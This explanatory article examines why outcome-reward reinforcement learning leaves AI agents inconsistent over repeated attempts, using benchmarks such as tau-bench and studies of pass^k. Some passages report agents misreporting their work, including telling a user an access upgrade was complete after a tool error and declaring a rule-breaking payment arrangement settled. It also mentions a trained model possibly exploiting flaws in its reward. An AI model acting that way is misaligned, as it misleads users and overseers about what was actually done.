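# Why training on outcome rewards leaves AI agents unreliable across repeated attempts

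## How every-attempt success is measured and how outcome rewards train an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a search of a booking database, and in many tasks by also talking to a user. An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even from the same starting point. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is often an outcome reward, which is given once, at the end of the attempt, and depends only on the final result.

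Outcome rewards can raise average success substantially. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training that rewarded only correct final answers and use of a set answer format raised a model's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every-attempt success, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of several attempts, is harder to achieve. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts but completed only 47.53% of tasks on all twenty attempts.

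### One refund request, eight attempts

A traveller asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a trip and refund the fare. The traveller booked an economy ticket three days ago without travel insurance and has since changed plans. The agent must follow domain rules, the written business policy of the company it works for. These rules allow any cancellation within 24 hours of booking or after the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy passenger must have travel insurance and be cancelling for a reason it covers, either health or weather. This traveller does not qualify, so the agent should refuse and leave the booking unchanged. The rules come from a simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where the cancellation tool does not check eligibility, so an agent that misapplies the rules can still cancel the ticket.

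Suppose the agent attempts this task eight times with the same booking and traveller. On six attempts it looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses. On the other two, the traveller explains the change of plan at greater length, and the agent cancels the ticket and issues the refund. Only the wording of the conversation differs. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, and a small difference in an early message can change the final decision.

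An attempt is one complete run from a fresh starting state, usually called a rollout in training. Three measures summarise repeated attempts, and all depend on the per-task success rate p, the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds.

- pass@1 is the average success rate over single attempts. For one task it equals p.
- pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one task, with independent attempts, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
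- pass^k (read "pass hat k"), or every-attempt success, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. For one task the probability is p^k.

The refund task succeeded in six of eight attempts, so it counts as 0.75 in the average that gives pass@1. It counts as a success for pass@8 and as a failure for pass^8. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can test many candidate programs and keep one that works. An airline can't do this with refunds, because each conversation affects a real booking.

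### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators usually run more than k attempts at each task. If c of n attempts succeed, the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Yao and colleagues use this share to estimate pass^k for one task, then average it over tasks. Their matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), which is one minus the share of sets in which every attempt fails.

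If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at a task and k = 8, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of the 20 attempts and 43,758 ways to choose eight of the 18 successes. The estimate is the second number divided by the first, or 0.347. Raising the observed success rate, 0.9, to the eighth power is quicker but gives 0.430.

The two figures differ because 0.9^8 assumes draws with replacement, so every draw has a 0.9 chance of success and the same successful attempt can be counted more than once. C(c,k)/C(n,k) assumes draws without replacement. The chance of success then falls from 18/20 on the first draw to 17/19 on the second and 11/13 on the eighth, because each success drawn leaves the two failures as a larger share of the remaining attempts.

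*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why evaluators should prefer the estimate without replacement. Any eight distinct attempts are independent trials, so they all succeed with probability p^8, and the average over all such sets has expected value p^8. The quicker method overestimates on average because the eighth power curves upward, so a lucky sample raises the estimate more than an unlucky one lowers it. If the true p is 0.9, a lucky 20 out of 20 raises the quick estimate from 0.430 to 1, while an unlucky 16 out of 20 lowers it only to 0.168. Over many such evaluations, the quick estimate would average 0.494, while the estimate without replacement would average the true value of 0.430.

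Neither method removes the effect of chance on a single evaluation. An agent with p = 0.95 succeeds on all twenty attempts about 36% of the time. Its estimated pass^8 is then 1, although the true value is 0.66.

### Why the average does not fix pass^k

Two agents with the same average can differ widely in every-attempt success. For example, one agent might have p = 0.75 on every task, while another always completes three quarters of the tasks and never completes the rest.

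| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Tasks with mixed results over eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 on every task | 0.75 | almost 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| p = 1 on three quarters of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

These agents would look equal if only pass@1 were reported. A company could use the agent in the lower row for the tasks it always completes and send the other tasks to staff. The company could not do this with the agent in the upper row, because it could not tell in advance which conversations would fail.

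The agents in the table are the two extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that when the success probability p varies across tasks, pass^k is the average of p^k, which is never lower than (average p)^k. An agent with the same p on every task therefore has the lowest pass^k possible for its average. The highest possible pass^k is the average itself, since p^k cannot exceed p. An average of 0.75 is compatible with any pass^8 from 0.10 to 0.75.

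An evaluator has to compute pass^k for each task before averaging, because raising the average success rate to the kth power can greatly understate the result. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent whose chance of success on each attempt is 0.2 for three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 for the rest, for a mean of 0.35. Raising 0.35 to the eighth power gives about 0.0002, but the agent's true pass^8 is about 0.042, about 200 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the easier quarter of the tasks.

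Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one success and at least one failure in k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for an agent that operates ordinary computer programs. So the agent completed about 36% of tasks every time, failed about 22% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. The mixed share can only grow as k grows, because more attempts give more chances to see both a success and a failure.

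### τ-bench and its first results

Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced the measure pass^k in June 2024 with the benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench). The benchmark has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. Each domain has databases, tools that read or change them, and a document of rules. A second language model, gpt-4-0613, simulates the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent.

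τ-bench checks success by comparing databases. When a conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with a goal state that a human annotator has fixed beforehand. In the refund request above, the goal state would be the original booking, untouched. A second check looks for required information in the agent's messages: in one shop task the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know the savings on offer, and the agent's replies must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the product of the two checks, so it is 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise.

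This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge the transcript, and it lets the agent reach the goal through different conversations. It works only if each task has a single correct end state. For example, if the customer's instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose differently each time, and a sound attempt could count as a failure. The annotators ran trial conversations with gpt-4-turbo and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those with few or no successes.

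Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 is necessary for a good conversation but may not be sufficient. The shop's rules require the agent to get explicit confirmation from the customer before any change to an order, but an agent that processes the right return without asking still produces the right database and scores 1.

The best model of the time, gpt-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline, an average of 48.2% across the two domains. If it had succeeded at the same rate on every shop task, its pass^8 there would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%. The measured value was just under 25%, so some tasks must have been much harder for it than others, and much of its every-attempt success came from tasks it seldom failed.

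Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, to 0 and the customer's to 1. The differences between attempts therefore came largely from the customer's phrasing, and pass^8 measured how well the agent handled eight versions of the same request. The researchers read 40 failed shop conversations and traced 4 to faults in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made a wrong decision under the domain rules, and in 19% it resolved only part of the request.

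### How outcome rewards train a model

A check such as τ-bench's can also serve as a training reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods trained a separate neural network, a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

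Training aims to maximise the expected reward over the training tasks, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is the average of p across those tasks, which is their pass@1. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that this signal gives a correct proof with a single typing error the same reward as complete nonsense. An agent that handles a long booking correctly but then enters the wrong number of bags likewise scores 0.

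Training changes the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible next actions. ("Policy" here doesn't mean the domain rules.) A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict the reward, so that each attempt can be compared with the prediction. GRPO works without that network by comparing each attempt with other attempts at the same task. One round of GRPO has five steps.

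1. Sample a group. The model makes several rollouts of the same task. DeepSeekMath used 64 for each question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. Score each outcome. Under RLVR a rollout receives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
3. Subtract the group mean from each reward, so that successes come out above zero and failures below it.
4. Divide by the spread of the rewards in the group, their standard deviation. The result is the advantage of the rollout: how much better or worse it scored than its group.
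5. Update the model. Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

The model then generates new rollouts, and the procedure repeats. To limit each update, the standard form of the algorithm ignores the gain from any change in probability beyond a set range and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

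If the eight refund conversations form a group, their six rewards of 1 and two of 0 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about 0.58, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433, or about −1.73. The update makes the six refusals somewhat more likely and more strongly discourages each of the two refunds.

If all eight conversations had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero, giving GRPO no training signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) With rewards of 1 and 0, only groups with mixed results provide a signal. For groups of size k, the expected share of mixed groups is pass@k minus pass^k on the training tasks.

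Later versions change some of the steps. For example, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the spread, and DAPO filters out tasks on which no rollout succeeds (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Dividing by the spread enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). All these versions still depend mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

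The formula stays the same when training moves from mathematics to agents. *AgentMath* (2025), for instance, applies it to whole trajectories in which a model uses tools to solve mathematical problems. But agent attempts can be much longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) contrasts reasoning tasks, where the model writes one answer of perhaps 500 to 30,000 tokens, with agent tasks, which take 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 tokens or more. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a wrong tool call on the third turn ruins an attempt, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

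Entropy measures the randomness of the model's choices. It is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens, and zero when a single token has all of it. The horizon is either the number of steps in an episode (one complete attempt) or the maximum number that the training set-up or benchmark allows. For example, τ-bench stops an agent after 30 actions.

There are four proposed explanations for why an agent trained in this way may still fail on repeated attempts:

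- The training objective is average success, so it gives no additional reward for completing the same task every time.
- Training brings on entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the randomness of the model's choices, which fixes some of the agent's errors in place along with its good habits.
- Training episodes are shorter than the tasks the agent later faces, so the agent has little practice with the problems that arise late in a long task.
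- The outcome reward misses some violations of the domain rules, and others occur so rarely in training that the agent seldom receives a penalty for them.

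## How far success falls over twenty attempts at the same business task

The scores given earlier for Claude Opus 5 come from Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark built by researchers at Microsoft and four universities. *One Success Isn't Reliability* describes its 507 tasks, set at five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of a digital bank, and the IT and HR desk of a consultancy. Each has about 100 tasks, its own databases and tools, and a document of domain rules, which ranges from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel group. The researchers based the structure of the tasks on confidential business support cases and invented all the records. They do not claim that the tasks are representative of such work.

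### What counts as a success

Every attempt at a task starts from the same database and the same opening message. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, then plays the customer or employee and gives further facts only when the agent asks for them. Both models generate text with some randomness, so both sides of the conversation vary across the twenty attempts.

As in τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the one correct end state. The attempt fails if a value is wrong, a record is missing or the agent made an extra change. On 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also judges the agent's final message, for example to see whether it revealed confidential information about a hotel. The agent must pass every check to succeed.

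In one insurance task, a customer asks for more time to pay an overdue $210. She has already had two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, the most the domain rules allow for her type of account. In a recorded attempt, the agent looked up her history, found the two arrangements and granted a third. Every tool call ran without an error and the agent told her the matter was settled, but it should have refused her request.

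Failures like this are hard to notice without the database check. The researchers examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, and in about 81% of them the agent changed the records at least once and then closed the conversation normally.

### Always passed, mixed and never passed

The table shows the seven models with the highest pass@1, excluding those the researchers trained themselves. The last three columns group the 507 tasks by how many of the twenty attempts succeeded.

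| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass^20 (%) | pass@20 (%) | Always passed | Mixed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | 47.53 | 79.09 | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 30.62 | 91.12 | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91 | 22.00 | 86.79 | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19 | 25.36 | 88.56 | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31 | 46.89 | 71.01 | 231 | 129 | 147 |
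| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 | 17.60 | 93.89 | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 10.93 | 89.35 | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The researchers evaluated 18 models. Their main leaderboard has 17 rows, made up of 14 of those models plus three fine-tuned models covered in the next section. An appendix contains results for the other four (GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.5) and the repeated-attempt scores for all 18.

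The researchers calculated the pass^20 column by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, the quick estimate that runs too high. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still adds 0.36 of a task to the total. They chose this method because the estimate without replacement counts any task with fewer than twenty successes as zero, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. GPT-5.4 has a pass^20 of 30.62%, but it passed 128 of 507 tasks, or 25.2%, on all twenty attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the two percentages are the same.

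GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, with a difference well within the margin of error. But Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Astra also had more than four times as many tasks that it never passed.

About 70% of Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. On tasks with mixed results, the two models did about equally well, with Astra succeeding on 50% of attempts and Kimi-K3 on 55%. So Astra was no steadier than Kimi-K3 on these tasks, but it had far fewer of them.

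A low pass^k can therefore mean that an agent cannot do some tasks at all, or that it can do them but not consistently. More attempts would not fix most of Astra's failures, while Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but often failed to solve them again.

Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed are possible. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 116 of those 147 at least once. Astra might also pass some of them with more attempts, since an agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail all twenty attempts 36% of the time. A later section examines whether Astra makes the same mistake each time.

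The split also affects training, because GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts with mixed results. If these had been training tasks with twenty rollouts each, GRPO could have learned from about 80% of Kimi-K3's groups and 25% of Astra's.

Inconsistency also affects cost. The researchers estimated the cost of each model's attempts from listed prices. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about $0.13, while Astra cost $0.29. But when total cost is divided by the number of tasks a model passed all twenty times, Astra is cheaper, at $7.45 compared with $9.76 for GPT-5.6-sol and $20.68 for Kimi-K3.

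The same models are much more consistent on short tasks. The researchers also gave eight of them HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python programming problems, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 93.90% of attempts and solved 88.41% of problems all five times. For Astra the figures were 94.76% and 94.51%. Five attempts are an easier test than twenty, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation. Still, a model that succeeds consistently on short programming problems may not do so in long conversations with tools and domain rules.

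### What the failures look like

The researchers sorted the failed attempts with fixed rules, applied in order, so that each attempt received the first label that fitted. Averaged over 14 models, the shares were:

- Tool usage, 79.9%: a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent did not recover.
- No state-changing action, 2.9%: the agent looked up what it needed but never made the required change.
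- Incomplete user resolution, 7.0%: the agent ended with an unfinished or contradictory reply, or without a confirmation it needed.
- Wrong state update, 10.3%: the agent made a change, but the wrong one.

In one attempt classified under tool usage, a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had some access. The agent should have removed the read-only access first, but instead it told him that the upgrade was complete.

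The researchers warn that the labels describe observable behavior and don't identify a unique cause. The order of the rules has a large effect on which label a failure gets. In one shop task, the agent broke off in the middle of its last sentence and also marked a support ticket as solved when it should have stayed on hold. The attempt counts as "incomplete user resolution" only because that rule comes before "wrong state update". Likewise, an attempt in which the agent broke a domain rule after an unrecovered tool error would fall under "tool usage". The 79.9% therefore can't show how many failures came from misapplied rules, or what part training played in them.

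Some failures may not be the agent's fault. The benchmark counts technical errors, such as a lost connection to the model, as failed attempts. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that the researchers audited for another purpose, 63 contained such an error. If these errors occurred at random and at that rate, an agent that never made a mistake would still fail at least one of twenty attempts on about 13% of tasks. The actual effect will differ between models.

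In the audit, two language models read 19,390 of the simulated user's messages and marked 6.3% as containing an important unsupported claim or a contradiction. Two people then checked 60 of the marked messages, and each agreed with only about half of the marks. The share of messages marked also varied by agent, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2. A detail invented by the simulated user could make an otherwise sound attempt fail, but the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

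### Randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans

A benchmark score alone does not separate these influences. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tries to separate them by changing one condition at a time. Its tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs. The agent mentioned earlier that completed about 36% of tasks on all ten attempts was Agent S3, a computer-use framework, running on GPT-5. In the experiments, the researchers ran each task three times and compared pass^3.

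The first experiment removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and preventing other requests on the same server from altering the calculations. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Each model's Pass^3 was still lower than its average success rate on a single run. Small differences in the computer's state can still lead an agent to act differently, even when it always chooses its most probable action.

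Giving the agent one fixed plan for all three runs, in addition to the deterministic settings, did not help much more. The Qwen model returned to 21.9%, about where it had started, OpenCUA reached 18.8%, and UI-TARS-1.5 dropped back to 16.9%. The agent wrote this plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, before trying the task, so a poor plan could lead to the same failure three times.

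The researchers tested the other conditions on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5. The table gives pass^3 in per cent.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier attempts | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
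| The same, with the plan revised after more attempts | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |
| Up to five retries without an explanation | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Clearer instructions had a large effect on GPT-5. The researchers read the program that scores each task and rewrote the instruction to state what the program would accept, without giving away the solution. GPT-5's pass^3 rose by 12.2 points and its average success by 10.5. Claude's pass^3 rose by 6.1 points and Kimi's by only 2.5. Kimi's average success also improved, but the net increase in tasks it completed every time was too small to rule out chance.

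The models did not change between these conditions, so the training reward was not the only cause of the failures that clearer instructions fixed. Some instructions allowed several reasonable readings, but the scoring program accepted only one. An agent that chose a different reading each time would pass on some runs and fail on others. Better training might still have helped it guess the more likely reading, or ask questions where the task allowed them. Even with clear wording, none of the three models was reliable. GPT-5 still failed to complete 42% of the tasks on all three runs.

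In some retries, a simulated user who knew the scoring result told the agent where its work differed from what the task required. Kimi's pass^3 was 13.8 points higher with this feedback than with the same number of retries and no explanation. These scores are not comparable with ordinary pass^3 because each of the three runs could contain several attempts.

Giving the agent a plan had mixed effects. The researchers told a system which of several earlier attempts at the same task had succeeded, and it compared the attempts and wrote a plan for the agent. One such plan raised GPT-5's score by 4.2 points and Kimi's by 5.3, but lowered Claude's by 4.1. The researchers suspect that Claude more often solves tasks by writing code, which can change files without showing anything on the screen, so the system missed what had gone wrong in the earlier attempts. The gains for GPT-5 and Kimi suggest that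 part of their unreliability came from choosing a weaker strategy on some runs. In ordinary use, though, an agent seldom has several scored attempts at the task it is about to do.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Both benchmarks above give a picture of models at one time. To follow progress across generations, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 onwards. The preprint covered 14 models and 18 months of releases, and the final version covers 15 models and 24 months. The researchers, who are at Princeton University, borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measured four things:

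- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks a constraint and how much harm follows.

They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, which they note may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

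The outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a task. With five attempts, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Unlike pass^k, it gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. If an agent's success rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9 on every task, its consistency score would be 0.64 both before and after, while its pass^5 would rise from almost 0 to 0.59.

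An error in the preprint's version of this formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores from 30% to 75%. Because of the error, those scores are the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome, so the least consistent model had mixed results on about 70% of tasks and the most consistent on about 25%.

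With the corrected formula, outcome consistency in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which the researchers describe as low across all models. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on roughly 75% to 80% of attempts, score between 0.81 and 0.87, and most of the others score around 0.7. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on 16.7% of attempts, scores 0.80, largely because it fails so regularly. The best agents therefore seem more consistent than those in the middle, though still far from steady.

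Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy has risen much faster than overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In the update to the final version, Princeton adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways, but they did not test this directly.

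The comparison between the accuracy and reliability trends depends on how the researchers built the scores. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents score high on reliability, so they have less room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

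Every-attempt success (pass^k) may still have risen despite this finding. Pass^k rises when an agent begins to succeed on tasks it used to fail, but the Princeton researchers designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them.

None of these studies can show how outcome rewards affected the models it compared. Astra and Kimi-K3 come from different companies and may differ in size, training data, and every stage of training. The Princeton researchers found that models trained to reason at length were generally more reliable than models that weren't, though reliability improved less than accuracy. This comparison is more relevant to outcome rewards, but reasoning models also write more before they act, which alone could affect reliability. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to test one model before and after outcome-reward training, with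 several attempts at each of the same tasks both times.

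## Every-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 before and after reinforcement learning and reported its success over one, two and three attempts. This is a small open model with about four billion parameters. The tasks came from the retail part of τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ2-bench keeps the shop and the airline, with revised tools, rules and scoring, and adds a telecoms company where the customer can also use tools.

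Reinforcement learning raised the model's average success rate from 66.4% to 74.9% and the share of tasks it completed on all three attempts from 43.2% to 51.2%. The trained model still failed at least once on about half of the tasks.

### How SENTINEL turns failures into training tasks

Developers usually train an agent on a fixed set of tasks. As the agent improves, more of these tasks become too easy to teach it anything, and the set may not cover the mistakes it still makes. SENTINEL adds new tasks during training, based on the agent's recent failures. It has three parts:

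1. The Controller looks for recurring mistakes. After every 12 batches of rollouts, a language model compares a sample of failed attempts with the tool calls that each task required. It also sees some successful attempts, so that it doesn't ask for more practice on skills the agent already has.
2. The Proposer writes up to ten new tasks that target those mistakes. It first carries out a valid series of tool calls in the simulated shop, then writes a customer request that calls for them. This ensures that the task is possible and has a known correct result.
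3. The Solver is the agent in training. It attempts each task eight times, and GRPO updates it from the results. The new tasks join the original ones in the training set.

For example, if the agent keeps changing the wrong order, the Proposer can write a request from a customer who has several orders with overlapping products. In early rounds, the Controller mostly found missing steps, such as a price difference that the agent never calculated. In later rounds, it found subtler errors, such as making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it.

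The main reward requires an attempt to pass the same two kinds of check as in τ-bench, on the final database and on the information given to the customer. Wang and colleagues then subtract:

- 0.5 if the agent changes a record without first authenticating the customer
- 0.15 for each tool call that repeats the previous one exactly
- 0.1 for a badly formed tool call
- 0.0001 for each token of excess length.

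An agent that makes the correct refund without checking who the customer is would score 0.5 instead of 1. SENTINEL's reward therefore depends on how the agent reached the result as well as on the result itself, so it is not a pure outcome reward.

Training and testing used the same domain rules and tools but different customers, orders and products, so the agent could not have succeeded by memorising the test records.

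### Results over three attempts

Wang and colleagues compared the original model with two trained versions. One was trained on general synthetic tasks that existed before training began, and the other used SENTINEL. In the table, pass^1 is the same as pass@1, the average success rate.

| Training | pass^1 (%) | pass^2 (%) | pass^3 (%) | pass^3 divided by pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 0.65 |
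| General tasks | 69.0 | 55.6 | 47.4 | 0.69 |
| SENTINEL | 74.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 0.68 |

Training on general tasks raised every-attempt success (pass^3) by 4.2 points and the average by 2.6. With SENTINEL, the gains were 8.0 and 8.5 points, respectively. The ratio in the last column rose slightly in both cases because pass^3 grew by a larger proportion than the average.

These scores can also be used to calculate how many tasks had mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure in three attempts. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance of mixed results is 3(p − p²). Averaged over all tasks, this is three times the difference between pass^1 and pass^2. For the untrained model, it is 3 × (66.4% − 51.6%), or 44.4%.

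| Training | Passed all three (%) | Mixed (%) | Failed all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 44.4 | 12.4 |
| General tasks | 47.4 | 40.2 | 12.4 |
| SENTINEL | 51.2 | 43.2 | 5.6 |

Training on general tasks made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time, but did not reduce the share it failed on all three attempts. Training with SENTINEL more than halved that share. It barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed on some attempts but not others, probably because the agent became reliable on some of these tasks and began to succeed occasionally on others that it had failed every time.

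*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that training can extend an agent's abilities. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models even when both had many attempts at each task. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents had fewer turns to finish a task.

Wang and colleagues do not give error bars or the number of attempts behind their scores, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also tested only one small model in one domain. Results were better with SENTINEL than with general tasks, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters. But the study included no run without the deductions for skipped authentication, repeated calls and long replies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the untrained model came from the outcome reward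 itself.

### Starting from a stronger model

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate 2,872 recorded attempts at retail tasks. This step alone raised average success from 66.4% to 74.3%, almost as high as SENTINEL had reached without it.

Reinforcement learning on general tasks then lowered the average to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. The researchers suggest that the model trained on general tasks may have begun to repeat tool calls or exploit flaws in the reward. They reported only the average for these runs, so the effect on pass^3 is unknown.

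*Salesforce Koa* (2026) likewise found little improvement on τ2-bench from further training a model that had already received reinforcement learning. The average was 68.64% before this training, 69.41% after more reinforcement learning and 70.04% after supervised fine-tuning instead. Reinforcement learning did more on a separate test of tool use over several turns, where it raised accuracy from 54.12% to 59.50%, while supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it.

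### Thinkingbox's training runs

*One Success Isn't Reliability* also describes training three Qwen models with GRPO. The only reward was the pass or fail result from Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of 507 business tasks described earlier. There were no deductions for how the agent worked, so these runs test outcome rewards more directly than SENTINEL does.

The training tasks were separate from the 507 test tasks. To choose them, the researchers had each untrained model try a larger pool of tasks and estimated its success rate on each one. They excluded tasks where the estimated rate was below 8% or at least 90%, which left 187 training tasks for Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, they also excluded tasks with a rate of 60% or more, which left 168 and 157 tasks respectively.

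Training updated all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. The other two models were trained with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. Different language models played the customer in training and in the test, so the improvement did not depend on one simulated customer's habits.

| Model | pass@1 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) | Estimated pass^2 before (%) | Estimated pass^2 after (%) |
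|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 60.78 | 38 | 51 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.94 | 53.17 | 21 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.65 | 13.33 | 2 | 8 |

The improvement varied by domain. Qwen3.8-27B gained 14.5 points on the bank's IT desk but only 3.9 in the shop, where it was already strongest. Qwen3.5-9B gained 22 points in the shop and only about one point at each of the two internal support desks.

All these scores come from the best checkpoint, or saved version, of each training run. In describing the training, the researchers do not say which tasks they used to select it. If they used the test tasks, the scores after training would be somewhat too high.

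The researchers report pass^20 only for the untrained models: 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B, 3.83% for Qwen3.6-27B and zero for Qwen3.5-9B. They also ran the trained models twenty times on each task, but left them out of the tables of repeated-attempt results. The published averages alone cannot show whether training led the models to succeed on every attempt at more tasks, or mainly to succeed occasionally on tasks they had always failed.

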